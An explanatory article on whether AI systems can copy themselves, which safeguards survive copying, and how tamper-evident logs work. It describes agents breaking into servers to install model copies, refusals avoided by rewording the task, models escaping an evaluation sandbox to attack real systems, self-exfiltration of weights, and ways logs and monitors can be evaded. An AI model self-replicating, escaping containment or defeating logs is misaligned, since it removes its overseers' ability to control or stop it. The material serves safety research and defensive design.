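# Logs and failsafes that survive the copying of an AI system

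## What does an AI leave behind when it is copied?

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model, which is a set of files, and the ordinary software and hardware around it. The software passes instructions to the model, carries out the actions it selects, blocks some of its outputs, keeps logs and lets an operator switch it off. Many of the measures that constrain the system are part of this surrounding software and hardware rather than the model.

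Copying can separate a model from its safeguards. Someone can move the model's files to another computer, and the model will run there with or without the filters, the log and the off switch. The problem is how to ensure that a copy cannot run without its safeguards, even if the system copied itself. Proposed solutions draw on cryptography, chip design and model training, and all depend on knowing which safeguards are in the copied files and which are elsewhere.

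### The parts of a deployed AI

A model's *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it computes its outputs. They are stored as files. The larger of the two models described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of about 65 gigabytes, and it runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest commercial models take up terabytes, according to the American research organisation RAND (2024).

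Weights do nothing by themselves. The *harness* is the software around a model that feeds it prompts, gives it tools and carries out its actions. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes a basic cycle in which the harness receives a prompt, calls the model, executes the action specified in the model's output, observes the result and repeats. An AI that works this way is an *agent*. The paper divides a harness into eight components, several of which are safeguards. The sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses the agent can reach. The permission model determines which actions within those limits need a person's approval. Another component checks outputs and keeps logs.

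The *system prompt* is the standing text that the harness gives the model at the start of its work. Suppose a company's agent orders supplies and pays the invoices, and its system prompt forbids payments to new suppliers without approval. The model will usually comply. But written instructions guide a model without binding it, as Gertler and colleagues point out, and a rule that must hold needs a check outside the model's discretion. Here, the check would be code that holds back the payment until an employee clicks a button, whatever the model has written.

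Other safeguards sit outside the model. Filters and monitors are separate programs, often smaller models, that read the main model's inputs and outputs. The log records what the agent did. Account permissions decide which mailbox, database or bank account it can use, and network limits decide which addresses it can contact. Secret keys and passwords are stored on the hardware. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a desktop agent whose code runs in a walled-off virtual machine. The user's credentials stay in the computer's own key store, and the virtual machine gets only a limited pass for that session, which the operator can revoke separately.

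The boundary of the harness is partly a matter of taste. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* counts the tools and the environment as separate from the harness, whereas Gertler and colleagues include the tool interfaces and the sandbox in it. For copying, the distinction that matters more is between files, which a person or program can take, and services, accounts and machines, which stay where they are.

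The safeguards left behind when an AI is copied tend to be the stricter ones. Anthropic writes that training, system prompts and filters based on AI models affect only what an agent tends to do, because models are probabilistic, while sandboxes and network limits restrict what it is able to do. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Anthropic's coding agent a prompt with an inconspicuous instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only controls on the environment, such as a block on the outgoing message, would have stopped this. A copy on somebody else's machine has no such block unless somebody there installs one.

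OpenAI has made one rough measurement of how much the surrounding layer can matter. In July 2026 its models bypassed the isolation controls of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and to third parties, and the company then developed a new test for this behaviour. Gertler and colleagues write that, according to OpenAI, the production harness and system prompt can cut the measured propensity to attack out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold compared with the research set-up. This is a developer's preliminary figure for a single evaluation, and nobody ran the test on a stolen copy. Still, the weights do not contain whatever part of that reduction came from the harness and prompt.

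### Three ways out of the developer's control

In a theft, an intruder or an employee takes the weights. The thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, to use the weights "without restrictions or monitoring", in RAND's words. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights because it contains much less information and more people need to know it, and a thief might also infer it from the weights. By 2024 RAND counted one irreversible leak of a model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably a second, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. After a theft, the thief or whoever receives the files from the thief controls the machine on which the copy runs.

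**The AI copies itself.** *Self-exfiltration* means that an AI moves its own weights out of the systems its developer controls, and *self-replication* means that it sets up a second running instance of itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed that some models can self-replicate in a test environment, though success rates varied widely. The agents broke into a deliberately vulnerable server, transferred the weights and the harness, and started the model there. Such a copy needs nothing from outside once the transfer is complete. In one chain of copies across four rented machines, the agent also passed on its original prompt.

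An AI can copy its weights only if it can access them. The Claude and GPT models in these experiments ran on their developers' servers and could not access theirs, so they installed the weights of Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, instead. It is also less clear who controls the machine than it is after a theft. The server's owner can still unplug it, but the agent has administrator rights and the owner may not know it is there.

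**Download of an open-weight model.** An *open-weight model* is one whose weights its developer has published for anyone to download. The developer permits the copying and has accepted the consequences in advance. OpenAI explains on its help page for gpt-oss that the models run on machines the user controls or through a hosting company, so one of those two has control. In the model card, OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot add protections or revoke access after release, and that determined attackers could train the refusals away. It adds that some users will have to build their own versions of the system-level protections that OpenAI's services provide.

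The routes can mix. In a minority of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent noticed that the weights were public and downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website that hosts published models, instead of copying them from its own machine.

A missing harness is not much of an obstacle on any of these routes, because good harnesses are free. The choice of harness does affect performance. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 programming tasks in which the same Claude model solved 2% with one harness and 12% with another. Air and colleagues used two open-source harnesses for the Qwen models, both in a mode that runs commands without the usual request for approval. Someone who obtains bare weights can therefore give the model tools again in an afternoon, and has no particular reason to restore the approval step.

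### One agent, copied twice

We return to the purchasing agent and assume that the company runs the model on its own servers. The agent has seven protections. The first is a *trained refusal*, a tendency acquired in training to decline certain requests. In the first copy, someone has taken only the weight files. The second copy also includes the harness and the system prompt.

| Safeguard | Where it sits | On a copy of the weight files alone? | On a copy of weights, harness and prompt? |
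|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | In the weights | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | In a text file that the harness loads | No | Yes, but anyone with the file can edit it |
| Output filter | On a separate server | No | No |
| Action log | Recording code in the harness, entries on a company server | No | The code, yes; the past entries, no |
| Spending limit | At the company's bank | No | No |
| Off switch | In the control panel of the company's server | No | No; it stops only the original |
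| Encrypted weights | On the stored files, with the key kept elsewhere | Yes, if the files came from storage; no, if they came from the memory of a running server | The same, unless the key was among the harness files |

Some of these answers would change if the safeguards were built into the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, places permission gates, budget control and audit traces there. If a company followed this design, its spending limit would be a few lines of code that are copied along with the rest of the harness. The limit would help if the person or program making the copy was careless or wanted to keep it, but it would do little to stop someone who wanted to remove it.

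The logging code may still run on the copy, but the new operator decides whether it records anything and where the entries go. The company's original log may show the agent's last commands or an unusually large transfer, but it will not show anything the copy does afterwards.

The bank's limit applies to the account, not the agent. A copy without the company's credentials is no longer subject to the limit, but it also can't access the money. A copy with the credentials faces the same limit as anyone else who uses the account, and the bank can close the account altogether. So a control placed on something the copy needs can still restrict the copy, even though the copied files contain no trace of that control.

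Encryption is the only protection in the table that could make the copy useless. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit. But an ordinary processor can only compute with decrypted weights, so the server running the model holds a readable version in its memory. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who has already broken into that server and reached the unencrypted weights, and now has to get them out over the network.

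### Add-on safeguards and required secrets

An *add-on safeguard* is a component that stops, filters or records an AI but isn't needed to run it, such as the output filter, the log, the spending limit or the off switch. A *required secret* is a key, licence or device without which the model does not run or gives no useful output, such as the key to the encrypted weights. A copier can use the model without its add-on safeguards but not without its required secret, and whoever controls the machine can usually remove any add-on safeguard that was copied with the model.

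A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so nobody can leave them behind by accident when copying it. But the model can work without them, and further training can weaken or remove them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that releasing the weights may allow the removal of any safeguards "trained into or deployed with the model".

A *failsafe* is a mechanism that brings a system to a safe state, usually off, when something goes wrong. It can *fail open*, which means the system runs unless something intervenes, or *fail closed*, which means the system stops unless permission is present. The off switch in the example fails open because the agent works until a stop command arrives, and a stop command never reaches a copied system. Air and colleagues warn that once an agent has begun to spread there is "no single off switch", because somebody has to disable every copy.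 A fail-closed version would require the agent to fetch a new permit from the company every hour, but the agent would also stop whenever the permit server had a fault.

Failing closed is not enough by itself, because if the hourly check is a line of code in the harness, the new operator can delete it. In that case the permit is only an add-on safeguard. It is a required secret only if it contains something the computation needs, such as the key that decrypts the weights. Even then, an operator who can read the machine's memory may need only one valid permit, since they can save the decrypted weights.

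### Hashes, keys and signatures

Engineers also distinguish between *tamper-evident* systems, which are designed to reveal alterations, like the seal on a medicine bottle, and *tamper-resistant* systems, which are designed to be difficult to alter, like a bank vault. A seal is useful only if somebody checks it, which is a drawback when the copy is running on a thief's computer. Both kinds of system often rely on the same few cryptographic tools.

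A *hash* is a short value of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file. SHA-256, a common formula, produces 256 bits whether the file holds one sentence or an entire model. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A company can therefore deposit the hash of today's log with an outsider and compute it again next year. If the two values differ, the log has changed. Investigators can also use a hash to identify a known model's weights on a seized disk, but they cannot use it to tell the original from a copy, because both have the same hash. If a thief changes even one number in the weights, the hash no longer matches.

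An *encryption key* is a secret number that a program uses to scramble a file and to restore it. Without the key the file is unreadable, and a 256-bit key has too many possible values for anyone to try them all. Such a key takes up 32 bytes, while the gpt-oss file takes up 65 gigabytes, so encryption lets people guard a very small file instead of a very large one. But anyone who can read the key can copy it, which is why there is interest in chips that use a key internally and never output it.

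A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. Signing software computes the hash of a file and combines it with the private key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this content. A developer could sign its approved harness, and a machine built to check signatures could refuse to run an altered one. A thief's machine will run the altered harness unless its hardware enforces the check. The signature also stays valid when someone copies the file, so it doesn't show where the file is now or who is running it. To learn that, a distant party needs a signed statement from the processor about the code it has loaded, a technique called *remote attestation*.

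## Can AI systems already copy themselves?

AI systems can copy themselves in tests. Since December 2024, several research groups have reported AI agents that set up a working copy of a model on another machine, and in 2026 agents did this on machines they had first broken into. The researchers made this easier by telling the agents to replicate, leaving the weights in readable files and choosing targets with few or no defences. The experiments therefore don't show how well an agent would do against encrypted weights or a closely watched network.

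### The first tests, 2024 and 2025

The earliest claim came from *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai. Researchers instructed a model from Meta and one from Alibaba to replicate themselves, in ten trials each. One model produced a working copy in 50% of its trials and the other in 90%, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, which noted that the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed. A commentary on the forum LessWrong, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, called the task "rather trivial". The agent copied itself to another file system in roughly 30 steps, many of them ordinary programming and command-line work.

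A few months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 systems at the same university, again with ten trials each, in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. A trial succeeded only if both the copied model and the copied agent software were running on the target and answering requests. Eleven systems managed this. Larger models did better, with success rising from 10% at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. The agents had access to the target from the start, and the target was a walled-off compartment on the researchers' own server. One difficulty was identifying and installing missing software. The researchers logged the agents' plans and actions for later analysis, but the logging did not block or delay copying.

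Pan and colleagues chose mainly open-weight models because an agent built on OpenAI's o1, for example, could copy its own software to another machine but not the model's weights. The copy would still send every request to OpenAI's server and would stop working if OpenAI shut that server down. As long as a model's weights stay with the developer, access to the developer's server works like a required secret.

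*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested models on 201 tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting model weights out, installing copies on new computers and keeping them running. On 15 of the 20 task families, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The Institute reported that models were good at tasks such as using a cloud provider's interface but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines. It added that a model could pass every component task and still fail at the whole sequence. Because the benchmark scored the parts separately, it produced no complete copy that anyone could examine for missing safeguards.

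### Breaking in and copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at the Berkeley group Palisade Research added a step that the Fudan agents had not needed, which was breaking into the target system. They put an agent and a set of model weights in one compartment of a server, and a web application with one deliberate weakness in another. They gave the agent a single prompt to get into the target and set up a working copy of the model there, and nobody helped it after that.

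The researchers tracked eight milestones. Four covered the break-in: finding the application, obtaining login details, logging in and gaining administrator rights. The other four were finding the model files, transferring the weights, starting the model on the target and getting an answer from it. A run counted as a success once the copy answered a request, whether or not the copy could then copy itself.

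| Agent's model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 0 of 85 (0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
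| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. That is reasonable for measuring ability but less useful for predicting what an unmodified model will do. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4 falls from 33% to 15% and Qwen3.5-122B from 19% to 7%.

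Claude and GPT installed Qwen's weights rather than their own, so the 81% for Opus 4.6 measures how well it can install another company's published model on a machine it has broken into. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B already matches GPT-5.4, but the two had different tasks. GPT-5.4 had to move a 119-gigabyte model in one session, while the Qwen model moved its own smaller files and handed the copying to a second agent that started afresh. The samples are also small, so 12 successes in 36 runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 50%.

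The Claude models had less trouble breaking in than completing a copy. Opus 4 gained administrator rights in all 36 of its runs, but it transferred the weights in only 8 and produced a working copy in only 2. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, gained administrator rights in 35 runs and produced a working copy in 29. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came in moving and installing the model. Runs that failed at this stage usually did so because the transfer timed out or the agent used up its context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

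Each successful copy included both the weights and the harness, and nothing in the set-up encrypted the weights or tied them to the first machine. The target had no web application firewall, no limit on repeated requests and no intrusion detection. The researchers recorded the runs from outside the experiment and published the traces, but the recording did not prevent any of the copying.

One safeguard, the model's trained refusals, did survive two rounds of copying. The team started further runs from machines on which an agent had installed a copy, to see whether that copy could replicate in turn. At the second step, the copies agreed to the task in all 114 runs and produced 10 working copies. At the third, they refused in 327 of 421 runs and produced 6 working copies in the other 94. But the refusals appeared in only one of the two sets of runs, and the researchers found that they could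 avoid the refusals by describing the task differently.

Air and colleagues ran a chain of four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine, and each copy broke into the next machine and started another. After 2 hours and 41 minutes, three new copies were running, and the researchers ended the experiment.

This was a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. The agents also didn't have to search for targets, because the researchers had configured each machine so that the target's name in the prompt led to the next machine. Outside a laboratory, an agent would have to find a server that is reachable, vulnerable and has suitable graphics processors. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main bottleneck, but they did not test it.

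Another group, from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow, has since built a prototype closer to a conventional computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, explains in his newsletter *Import AI 467* (Clark, 2026) that the worm runs an open-weight model on the graphics processors of the computers it has taken over and uses the model to work out how to infect more. It found weaknesses about 80% of the time, exploited about 53% of those and then copied itself in 88% of those cases, which Clark multiplies to get about 37% for a full attack. Ready-made tools did part of the copying, so the 88% is not comparable with Palisade's rate, where the agents had to work out the transfer and installation for themselves.

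### Small models on household devices

All of these copies needed fairly expensive hardware, which limits where they can go. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic published experiments on much cheaper machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) concludes that small models may be months away from replicating on internet-connected household devices. The experiments tested parts of the process separately.

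In one test, the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B got a model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware, which ranged from small hobbyist boards to data-centre chips. In another, the researchers split Google's Gemma4-26B across 15 off-brand Android television boxes costing about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. Wallstreetcn's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) points out that people, not an AI, set up the boxes.

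In the third test, which covered the spread itself, the researchers used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and started an agent running GLM-5.2, a large Chinese open-weight model. The agent reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. It installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model roughly a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2, on the devices rather than copying GLM-5.2 itself. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate server throughout. Switching off that server would have halted the whole experiment.

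The researchers had also removed a protection from Android's debugging interface, through which another computer can control the device. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, an owner normally has to switch the interface on and approve the connection, whereas the imitation devices accepted commands without any authentication. Some cheap television boxes leave the factory with the interface open, so the setup is less artificial than it sounds, but we can learn little from the test about devices with ordinary protection.

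A copy can include notes as well as weights and software. Centrum.cz reports that when Qwen3.5-9B passed its notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. Such notes are useful to an agent told to replicate, whereas an output filter or a log would not help it do so.

Zhou and Freeman write that models of 30 billion parameters or fewer can already do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when they combine them. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to reach the level at which GLM-5.2 completed the simplified test by the end of 2026. They write that small replicators that carry their own weights "may be possible soon after". *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, gave a broader warning that small models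 would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year.

The projection uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score for general ability. It assumes that a small model with GLM-5.2's score would be as reliable as GLM-5.2 at this task, which nobody had shown when the post appeared. No other open-weight model in Anthropic's test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The prediction would come true if a model of 30 billion parameters or fewer completed the same sequence unaided, but even then the result would apply only to devices without a lock.

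Copying would also be slow. At the rate the television boxes achieved, Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours to set up a model on a new device, and Gemma4-26B would need 71 to 150, whereas conventional malware can start working within seconds. Anthropic also estimated that a network the size of Kimwolf, a collection of more than two million hijacked devices, would support about 133,000 copies of the Gemma model, with a combined output equal to that of roughly 40 data-centre graphics processors. That is an unimpressive amount of computing power for two million infections, as Tom's Hardware points out, but Zhou and Freeman are more concerned that such a network, spread across two million places, has no central point at which anyone could turn it off.

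### Ability and tendency

The Palisade agents replicated because they were prompted to. Air and colleagues distinguish capability (whether a system can replicate if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries at all). They measured only capability, and the two could differ widely in the same AI.

The evidence on whether AI systems tend to copy themselves comes mostly from scenarios that researchers built to provoke copying. Pan and colleagues report that some systems copied themselves without explicit instructions while working on an unrelated task. The forum post *Self replication AI already can do it* (2025) explains that the researchers had planted a file in that scenario announcing a permanent shutdown of the old system. Air and colleagues cite a stronger effect in work by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents about plans to make it comply with harmful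 requests. The model then took an opportunity to send out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Air and colleagues also cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when given access to a cluster of machines and put under operational pressure.

By contrast, the AI Security Institute observed no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the ability it measured rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The evidence suggests that current models will sometimes copy themselves when they have a reason and an opportunity, but there is little sign that they generally seek to do so. Air and colleagues expect this to change as developers train agents for longer tasks, since an agent that keeps running is more likely to finish its work, but their experiments don't test this theoretical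 argument.

The distinction between a model's ability to copy itself and its tendency to do so matters less when a person starts the copying. A criminal can instruct a model to spread itself, and the model's own tendency then matters only if it refuses. Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile relaxed their rules on ability. Anthropic's safety policy once listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category that does not delay a release.

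### How conspicuous is a copy?

Some security specialists think the laboratory results exaggerate the danger. "They are testing in environments that are like soft jelly in many cases," the offensive-security expert Jamieson O'Reilly told The Guardian, as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He considers the Palisade study valuable and probably the first demonstration of its kind, but he expects much less alarming results in a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. He adds that an agent would be very hard to miss if it sent 100 gigabytes through the network every time it took over a machine. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School is also unimpressed, calling the result "more a worm with a planner attached" in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

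The Palisade paper also discusses detection, though not in reply to O'Reilly. Air and colleagues acknowledge that a replicating agent leaves signs, including large transfers and unusual activity on the graphics processors, but argue that these signs are hard to use. The agents transferred the files in several ways and set up each copy differently. The organisations that own the hardware a copy needs are also the ones that run AI models, and they move large model files all the time. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion.

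The 10-day figure covers intrusions in general, many of them quiet. A network that raises an alarm at any unexplained transfer of 100 gigabytes could react much sooner, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. O'Reilly is probably right about well-monitored companies, but his argument applies less to a television box in someone's home, where there may be no security team to notice the traffic.

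Size would also stop being an obstacle if the copy contained no weights. *Personality self-replicators* discusses agents built with OpenClaw, a framework in which around 50 kilobytes of text files define an agent. O'Reilly's 100 gigabytes is about two million times as much data. An agent could copy those files to another machine and connect them to a model that somebody else hosts. Such a copy would be easy to overlook, but it would depend on the hosting company, which could filter its requests, log them or close the account.

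### Cases outside a test

O'Reilly said in May 2026 that, as far as he knew, nobody had done this in the wild with a locally run language model. In October, Anthropic stressed that its experiments had not demonstrated a fully autonomous AI spreading across real household devices, according to Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns*. However, OpenAI's models did break into real systems during the cybersecurity evaluation of July 2026.

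Neither statement rests on a systematic search, and a slow replicator on unmonitored devices might go unnoticed for some time. Finding a model's weights on a hijacked machine would not prove that an agent made the copy, because a person could have put them there. To prove it, investigators would need a record of the agent's actions that the agent could not have altered.

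## What can a tamper-evident log show about an AI and its copies?

A tamper-evident log can show that an AI's weights left a machine, as long as something on or near the machine recorded the transfer. It can't show what the copy does afterwards, because the copy writes to a different log or to none. The cryptography protects only entries that already exist. Whether those entries are true and complete depends on who or what writes them.

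### Linking the entries

The basic design is a *hash chain*. The logging program starts from a fixed value h(0). For each new entry it uses a hash function H, such as SHA-256, to compute

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Each value therefore depends on its own entry and, through the previous value, on every entry before it. Suppose the purchasing agent pays an invoice in entry 500 of 1,000, and someone later changes the recorded amount. That changes the correct value of h(500) and every later value up to h(1000). An auditor who wrote down h(1000) before the change will get a different result when recomputing the chain. Deleting, inserting or swapping entries has the same effect.

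An auditor can detect changes to a log of any length by keeping its latest 32-byte hash where the person changing the log can't reach it. Someone who controls the whole file can alter entry 500 and recompute the remaining hashes in well under a second, and the new chain will be as consistent as the old one.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a current tamper-evident log for AI agents, a free Python package by Brian Kuan. The package writes one line for each tool call, model call, data access or approval, and anyone can check the chain of records without a key or an account. The article warns that an operator can still delete a day's records and reseal the chain without leaving a visible break.

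### Keys that the logger erases

One way to prevent such rewriting is to give the logger a secret key that it destroys after use. Bellare and Yee described this in *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs* (1997). Schneier and Kelsey developed it further in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), for logs on a machine that an intruder may later take over.

In simplified form, the logger and a trusted verifier share a starting key, k(1). For each entry, the logger does the following:

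1. It adds entry i to the chain and computes h(i).
2. It uses the key k(i) to compute a *message authentication code* for h(i), a short tag that only someone with the key can produce. It stores the tag beside the entry.
3. It computes the next key, k(i+1), as a hash of k(i), and erases k(i).

An intruder who arrives after entry 1,000 finds only k(1001), which lets them write false entries from that point on. To alter entry 500 they would need k(500), and nobody knows a practical way to reverse the hash and recover it from k(1001). The verifier still has k(1), so they can derive every key and check every tag. Bellare and Yee changed the key once per time period, which leaves entries from the current period exposed, whereas Schneier and Kelsey changed it after every entry.

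Old keys must also be erased from backups and virtual machine snapshots. Anyone who finds k(500) in one can rewrite everything from entry 500 onwards. The verifier could also forge the log, because the starting key works for writing as well as checking. Digital signatures avoid this second problem because the verifier needs only the public key.

Someone who copies the running logger along with the AI also copies the logger's current key. If the log has 1,000 entries at that point, both machines can then write a valid entry 1,001. The entry's tag shows that a logger with the right history wrote it, but not which one, because both loggers have that history.

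### Short proofs about long logs

Auditing only part of a hash chain is awkward. Suppose an outsider has only the final hash of a million-entry log and wants to confirm that entry 500 is in it. The operator has to supply data for all 999,500 later entries so that the outsider can recompute the chain to the end.

A *Merkle tree*, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this much cheaper. The logger hashes the entries, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single value remains, called the root. With four entries, whose hashes are A, B, C and D, the steps are:

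- AB = H(A, B)
- CD = H(C, D)
- root = H(AB, CD)

To prove that the second entry is in the log, the operator supplies A and CD. The auditor hashes the entry to get B, combines it with A to get AB, combines that with CD and checks that the result equals the root. This is an *inclusion proof*. The auditor doesn't need to see the other three entries, which is useful if they are confidential.

Doubling the length of the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A million entries fit into 20 levels, because 2^20 is 1,048,576, so the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. For a billion entries, it would be 960 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that a prototype using such a tree needed 3 kilobytes to prove that an event was in a log of 80 million events, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes.

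A *consistency proof* shows that a log still begins with all the entries of an earlier version, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor kept the root from when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The left half of the new tree should be the old tree. The operator supplies the hash of the right half, and the auditor combines it with the old root and checks that the result is the new root. Other lengths take a few more hashes, but for a million entries the proof never needs more than 21. An auditor can therefore check every day, by reading less than a kilobyte, that nobody has rewritten yesterday's log.

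*Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs for the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has used these proofs on a large scale for over a decade. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, set out the rules in RFC 6962 (2013) and revised them in RFC 9162 (2021). Major browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed promises or proofs from such logs, so a website owner has a strong reason to get the certificate logged. Model weights, by contrast, run whether or not they are logged.

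### What the mathematics leaves open

An intruder who can't rewrite a log may still be able to delete its latest entries. Suppose someone breaks in and the logger records the intrusion in entries 951 to 1,000 before the intruder notices and deletes them. The first 950 entries still have correct hashes and tags, so a reader can't tell whether someone shortened the log or the machine stopped there. If the logger writes an entry every minute even when nothing happens, a reader will at least have reason to be suspicious when the entries stop.

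An operator can also keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to a customer. Each log is consistent with its own earlier versions, so neither reader notices that there are two logs unless they compare roots with each other.

A *witness* helps with both problems. It is a party outside the operator's control that regularly stores the number of entries and the latest hash. For a Merkle tree, the witness asks for a consistency proof before it signs a new root, and careful readers accept only roots with its signature. An operator then can't show two different logs without the witness's cooperation. An intruder can delete without detection only what the logger has recorded since the witness last checked. With hourly checks, that may still be long enough to hide a replication, since each one took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiments by Air and colleagues.

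Kuan plans to fund his work with a hosted witness service, so he has an interest in recommending one. But Help Net Security is right that a witness the operator runs gives customers no extra assurance.

Write-once storage can protect the log entries themselves, because a machine can add records to it but not change or delete them. Ahmad, Lee and Peinado built a version for Linux in *HardLog* (2022), using a separate audit device attached to the computer. Before the computer carries out a security-critical operation, the log entry about it must reach the device. Less important entries reach it within 15 milliseconds. The system slowed ordinary programs by 6.3% on average. Sending every entry to a distant server before continuing would be much slower, and sending entries in batches gives an intruder time to delete the latest ones before they are sent.

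A tamper-evident log doesn't help with an entry that nobody wrote. In February 2026, OpenAI lost audit-log events from its developer platform because someone had misconfigured a service during a migration. A separate fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of events, so it learned of the loss from a customer. If the remaining entries had been linked in a hash chain, the chain would have passed every check.

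An agent that writes its own log could deliberately leave things out. The usual remedy is to record its actions at a point they have to pass through, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, on a machine the agent has no access to. The gateway records every command the agent sends through it, but not what the agent does by another route, for instance after breaking into the computer that runs its sandbox.

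### Proposed formats for agent logs

At least two people at small companies have proposed standard log formats for AI agents through the IETF. Both proposals are *Internet-Drafts*, which anyone can submit and which expire after six months unless the author renews them. The IETF has not adopted either as a standard.

*AIVS* (Stone, 2026) proposes a bundle that contains a hash-chained log, an optional signature, the public key and a short program for checking the chain. The first version of the draft dates from March 2026 and would have lapsed in September without a renewal. The hash of each row covers the row number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time and previous hash, but not the action's inputs and outputs. For the purchasing agent, the chain would protect the record that it used the payment tool at a certain time. But someone could later change the payment's recipient in the log,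 and the checking program would still report success. The draft nevertheless lists a change to "any field" as detectable.

Stone acknowledges that the format can't show whether the recorded actions took place, since a malicious agent could invent them and still produce a valid chain. The agent also supplies the timestamps itself.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) avoids the gap by hashing the complete record. This draft was revised on 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. It distinguishes records written before an action from those written afterwards, because a later record can't prove that anyone checked the action first. For high-risk systems, it requires a record before the agent sends a message, writes to a database or moves money. It recommends that a separate component write the log and sign it with its own key, except at the two lowest of the draft's five trust levels.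 Signatures and outside timestamps are optional.

To protect privacy, the format stores hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the text. An investigator who suspects that the agent ran a particular command can hash that command and look for a match, but can't read unknown commands from the log. That would be a serious handicap after an unexpected copy, unless the operator had kept the raw data in a separate system, as Sharif allows.

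Neither draft defines a record for copying an AI. Sharif's draft lists seven action types, including tool calls, decisions, delegation to other agents and errors. A command that sends the weights to another server would appear as a tool call, the same type as a command that looks up a price.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the records

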